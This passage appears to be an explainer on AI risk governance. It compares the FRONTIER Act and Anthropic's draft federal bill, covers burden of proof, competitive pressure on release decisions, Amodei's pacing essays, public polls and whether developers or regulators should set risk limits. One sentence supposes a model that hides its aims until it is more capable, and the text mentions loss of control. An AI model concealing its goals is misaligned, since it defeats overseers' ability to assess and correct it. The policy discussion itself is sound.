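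Laws that set no limit on risk can still change which risks a company tracks. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* traces how OpenAI's documents have treated persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI tracked it as one of four main dangers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. In April 2025, the company removed it because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm, though there was little sign that the danger itself had gone away. Much of the same risk returned in May 2026 as harmful manipulation, in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements.

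The United States has no federal law of this kind yet. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. American export controls have nevertheless already led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials can therefore act quickly, but export controls are a poor substitute for a public rule about how much risk is acceptable.

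### Who would have to prove what?

Two proposals for a federal law would divide the decision differently. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and its other sponsors include Representatives Lori Trahan and Scott Franklin. Anthropic circulated the second in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The table draws on a detailed newsletter account of the FRONTIER Act, amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, and on reports about Anthropic's proposal, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

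| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the largest developers | Private organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register |
| What they look for | Whether the developer's framework keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level | Whether a model poses an imminent risk of a listed kind |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
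| Who can stop it | The government, by an emergency order with limited court review | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The draft's threshold of 50 deaths matches California's definition, and OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands. Convincing a judge that the danger is imminent would be much harder than meeting that threshold. A model might give a terrorist group the knowledge for an attack three years later, or hide its aims until it is more capable. Officials could have good reason to fear either without being able to show that the harm is close.

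The burden of proof matters most when a risk can't be verified. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is 0.1% and the evidence is compatible with any risk from 0.01% to 3%. Neither the developer nor the government can show which side of the limit the risk is on. If the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough, as an aircraft manufacturer does for its aircraft, it can't release the model. If the government has to prove that the model is too risky, the developer can release it immediately.

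Under Anthropic's draft, the burden of proof would fall on the government. The FRONTIER Act would shift part of that burden to the largest developers, who would have to satisfy a verifier that their frameworks are adequate. But a poor verdict might not be enough to stop a release. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If Congress and the Commerce Department don't define an "acceptable" level of risk, each verifier will apply its own tolerance, and developers will have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

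CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz thinks the draft is stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than having no federal law, because it would override so many state rules. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would also replace state frontier safety laws, including California's and New York's (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators have been working on a third bill, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

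Six weeks after Politico published the draft, Amodei asked for a stricter law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposal. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A public agency would set capability thresholds that a developer could not exceed without matching improvements in safety. States could add stricter rules. The proposal would remove the need to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But Amodei didn't suggest threshold values, so the agency would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

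### How competition moves the limit

Anthropic's prospectus for investors shows the commercial pressure to release models. According to passages quoted by The Business Times, new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and a company that wants to stay among the leaders has to keep up a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Anthropic describes the financial returns on its safety work as unclear.

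Such pressure can change a company's tolerance for risk without changing the risk itself. In the invented example, the company gained $50 billion from a release and broke even at a 5% risk. Suppose holding the model back would also cost it $200 billion in value as customers left for a rival. Releasing the model would then leave it $250 billion better off than waiting, and its break-even point would rise to 25%. Society's break-even point would stay at 0.2% if the rival gained what the company lost.

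Competition can also make each company's contribution look small. Koessler and colleagues ask what an increase in risk should be measured against. If a developer counts only the danger its model adds to that from its rivals' models, and the rivals do the same, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Five companies that each add an independent 1% risk create a total risk of 4.9%, and each could truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only about a fifth of it. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose when it relies on this kind of reasoning and to also report its models' absolute risk, which helps protect it from fooling itself.

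Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
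3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step makes the other two possible, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't check that its rivals are slowing down too. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Ten days after the essay appeared, it released a new version of its Opus model. The release was technically consistent with Amodei's request for slower progress rather than a halt, but it shows how little one developer will change while the rest keep going. In November, Anthropic went further and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei presents as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

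Karpf (2026) offers a less generous reading in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing about the race to the bottom but pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can also start a race to the top, because rivals copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. This may well work for practices that put a company at little disadvantage. The argument is less convincing for a delay that would let a rival take the lead, and the change to Anthropic's policy suggests that the company sees the same difficulty.

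Governments also compete, and one that fears losing to a rival power may accept as much risk as a company that fears losing customers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

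### What does the public accept?

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for more safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Because the question also mentioned data security, some of the 80% may have been thinking of their privacy rather than catastrophes.

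The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it. Developers can't currently provide such proof. If a pollster explained this, some of these respondents might accept a small risk, while others might decide that they never want the technology.

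A regulator can't use either poll to decide whether to set the limit at one in 1,000 or one in a million. A pollster could ask people directly whether they would accept a one in 10,000 chance of a given disaster in return for, say, cures for several common cancers, but people find such small probabilities hard to tell apart, and their answers might depend heavily on the wording. Polls are better evidence of whether people want stricter or looser policy than of the exact limit they want.

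### Developers or public authorities?

The best arguments for letting developers decide are that they know more and can act faster. They have the models, the test results and the people who understand them. They can also change a decision overnight, while Obernolte himself calls lawmaking "a frustratingly slow process". The amuseonx newsletter warns that outside review could become a bottleneck. If only three organisations were qualified to assess models and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would effectively be a ban, and a new company might run out of money before its model was assessed.

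Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and patients who might benefit from AI research haven't consented to a slower pace, just as the public hasn't consented to a catastrophe. This is a serious argument against setting the risk limit at zero. The two harms still aren't equal, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a developer can release a delayed model later.

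Developers' knowledge of how a model works is a reason to let them estimate the risk, but it doesn't give them special insight into how much danger other people should accept. Their knowledge is also incomplete. Koessler and colleagues note that governments have better information about terrorists' intentions and society's weak points, both of which affect how much harm a model could do.

Speed is a better argument for letting developers set the limit, but they can also move quickly when a regulator sets it. Aviation regulators settled on one in a billion decades ago, and engineers can work to that figure without asking permission for every decision. An AI regulator could likewise fix the acceptable risk and the burden of proof in advance, leaving developers to apply the rule and independent assessors to check their work.

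The case for having a public authority set the limit is that the people exposed to the risk did not agree to it. Shareholders and customers choose to deal with an AI company, but most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill did not. Anthropic largely accepts this. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". It is hard to defend leaving the limit to developers when the head of a leading one says this.

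A national regulator would only partly solve the problem of consent. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote for the officials who would decide how much risk American companies may impose on them. A published limit would still help them, because their governments could see how much risk was allowed and object to it.
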